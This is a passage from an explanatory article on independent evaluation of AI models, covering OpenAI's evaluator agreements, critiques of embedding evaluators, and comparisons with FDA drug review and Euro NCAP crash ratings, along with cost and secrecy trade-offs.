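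Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. He also argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators get only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use. Goodfire's findings will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, so he thought its role looked more like contract work than independent assessment. That work may still make the models safer, but it does less to inform the public.

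Kalkar and colleagues criticize embedding more broadly. Evaluators and company staff often know each other socially and think about AI risk in similar ways, and working side by side could strengthen both the social ties and the shared views. The evaluators may then concentrate on the catastrophic risks that interest developers and neglect everyday harms, such as biased screening of job applicants. Embedding is still one of the few ways to learn what happens during training, so it may be better to keep it and add other evaluators with different interests.

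### Cost, speed and secrecy

Drug review is slow. The FDA aims to review most new drugs in about ten months, and an AI company may replace its model more than once in that time. But rushing reviews can also be dangerous. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should treat AI models differently from drugs. Auditors could review a company's security and management periodically, since these change slowly, and check its models automatically. A major release or serious incident would prompt a new review, and earlier conclusions would expire once the facts behind them changed.

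Cost is a smaller problem for tests that a computer can run in a day than for experiments with people. But a full system of evaluators, overseers and appeals would be expensive, and small developers could struggle to pay for it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest charging fees that rise with the size and complexity of the work and reserving independent checks for uses that could do serious harm.

Car safety offers a cheaper model. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points to Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997. The tests are voluntary, but carmakers take part because they value a good rating. Similar ratings could help customers compare chatbots on faults they care about. They would do less to reduce dangers mainly to other people, although Euro NCAP partly addresses this by also rating how well cars protect pedestrians.

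Openness about data is the hardest part of the medical model for AI companies to copy. A drug company can patent its molecule, so a rival that reads all of its trial data still cannot sell the drug until the patent ends. AI companies rely much more on keeping their methods secret, and even describing how fast their research is progressing could help a competitor. Evaluators can also be a security risk. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

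Defenders of outside audits reply that a board or regulator could read the full report while the public saw a shorter one. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access. An evaluator who still could not see enough would report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not get a clean result by withholding information.
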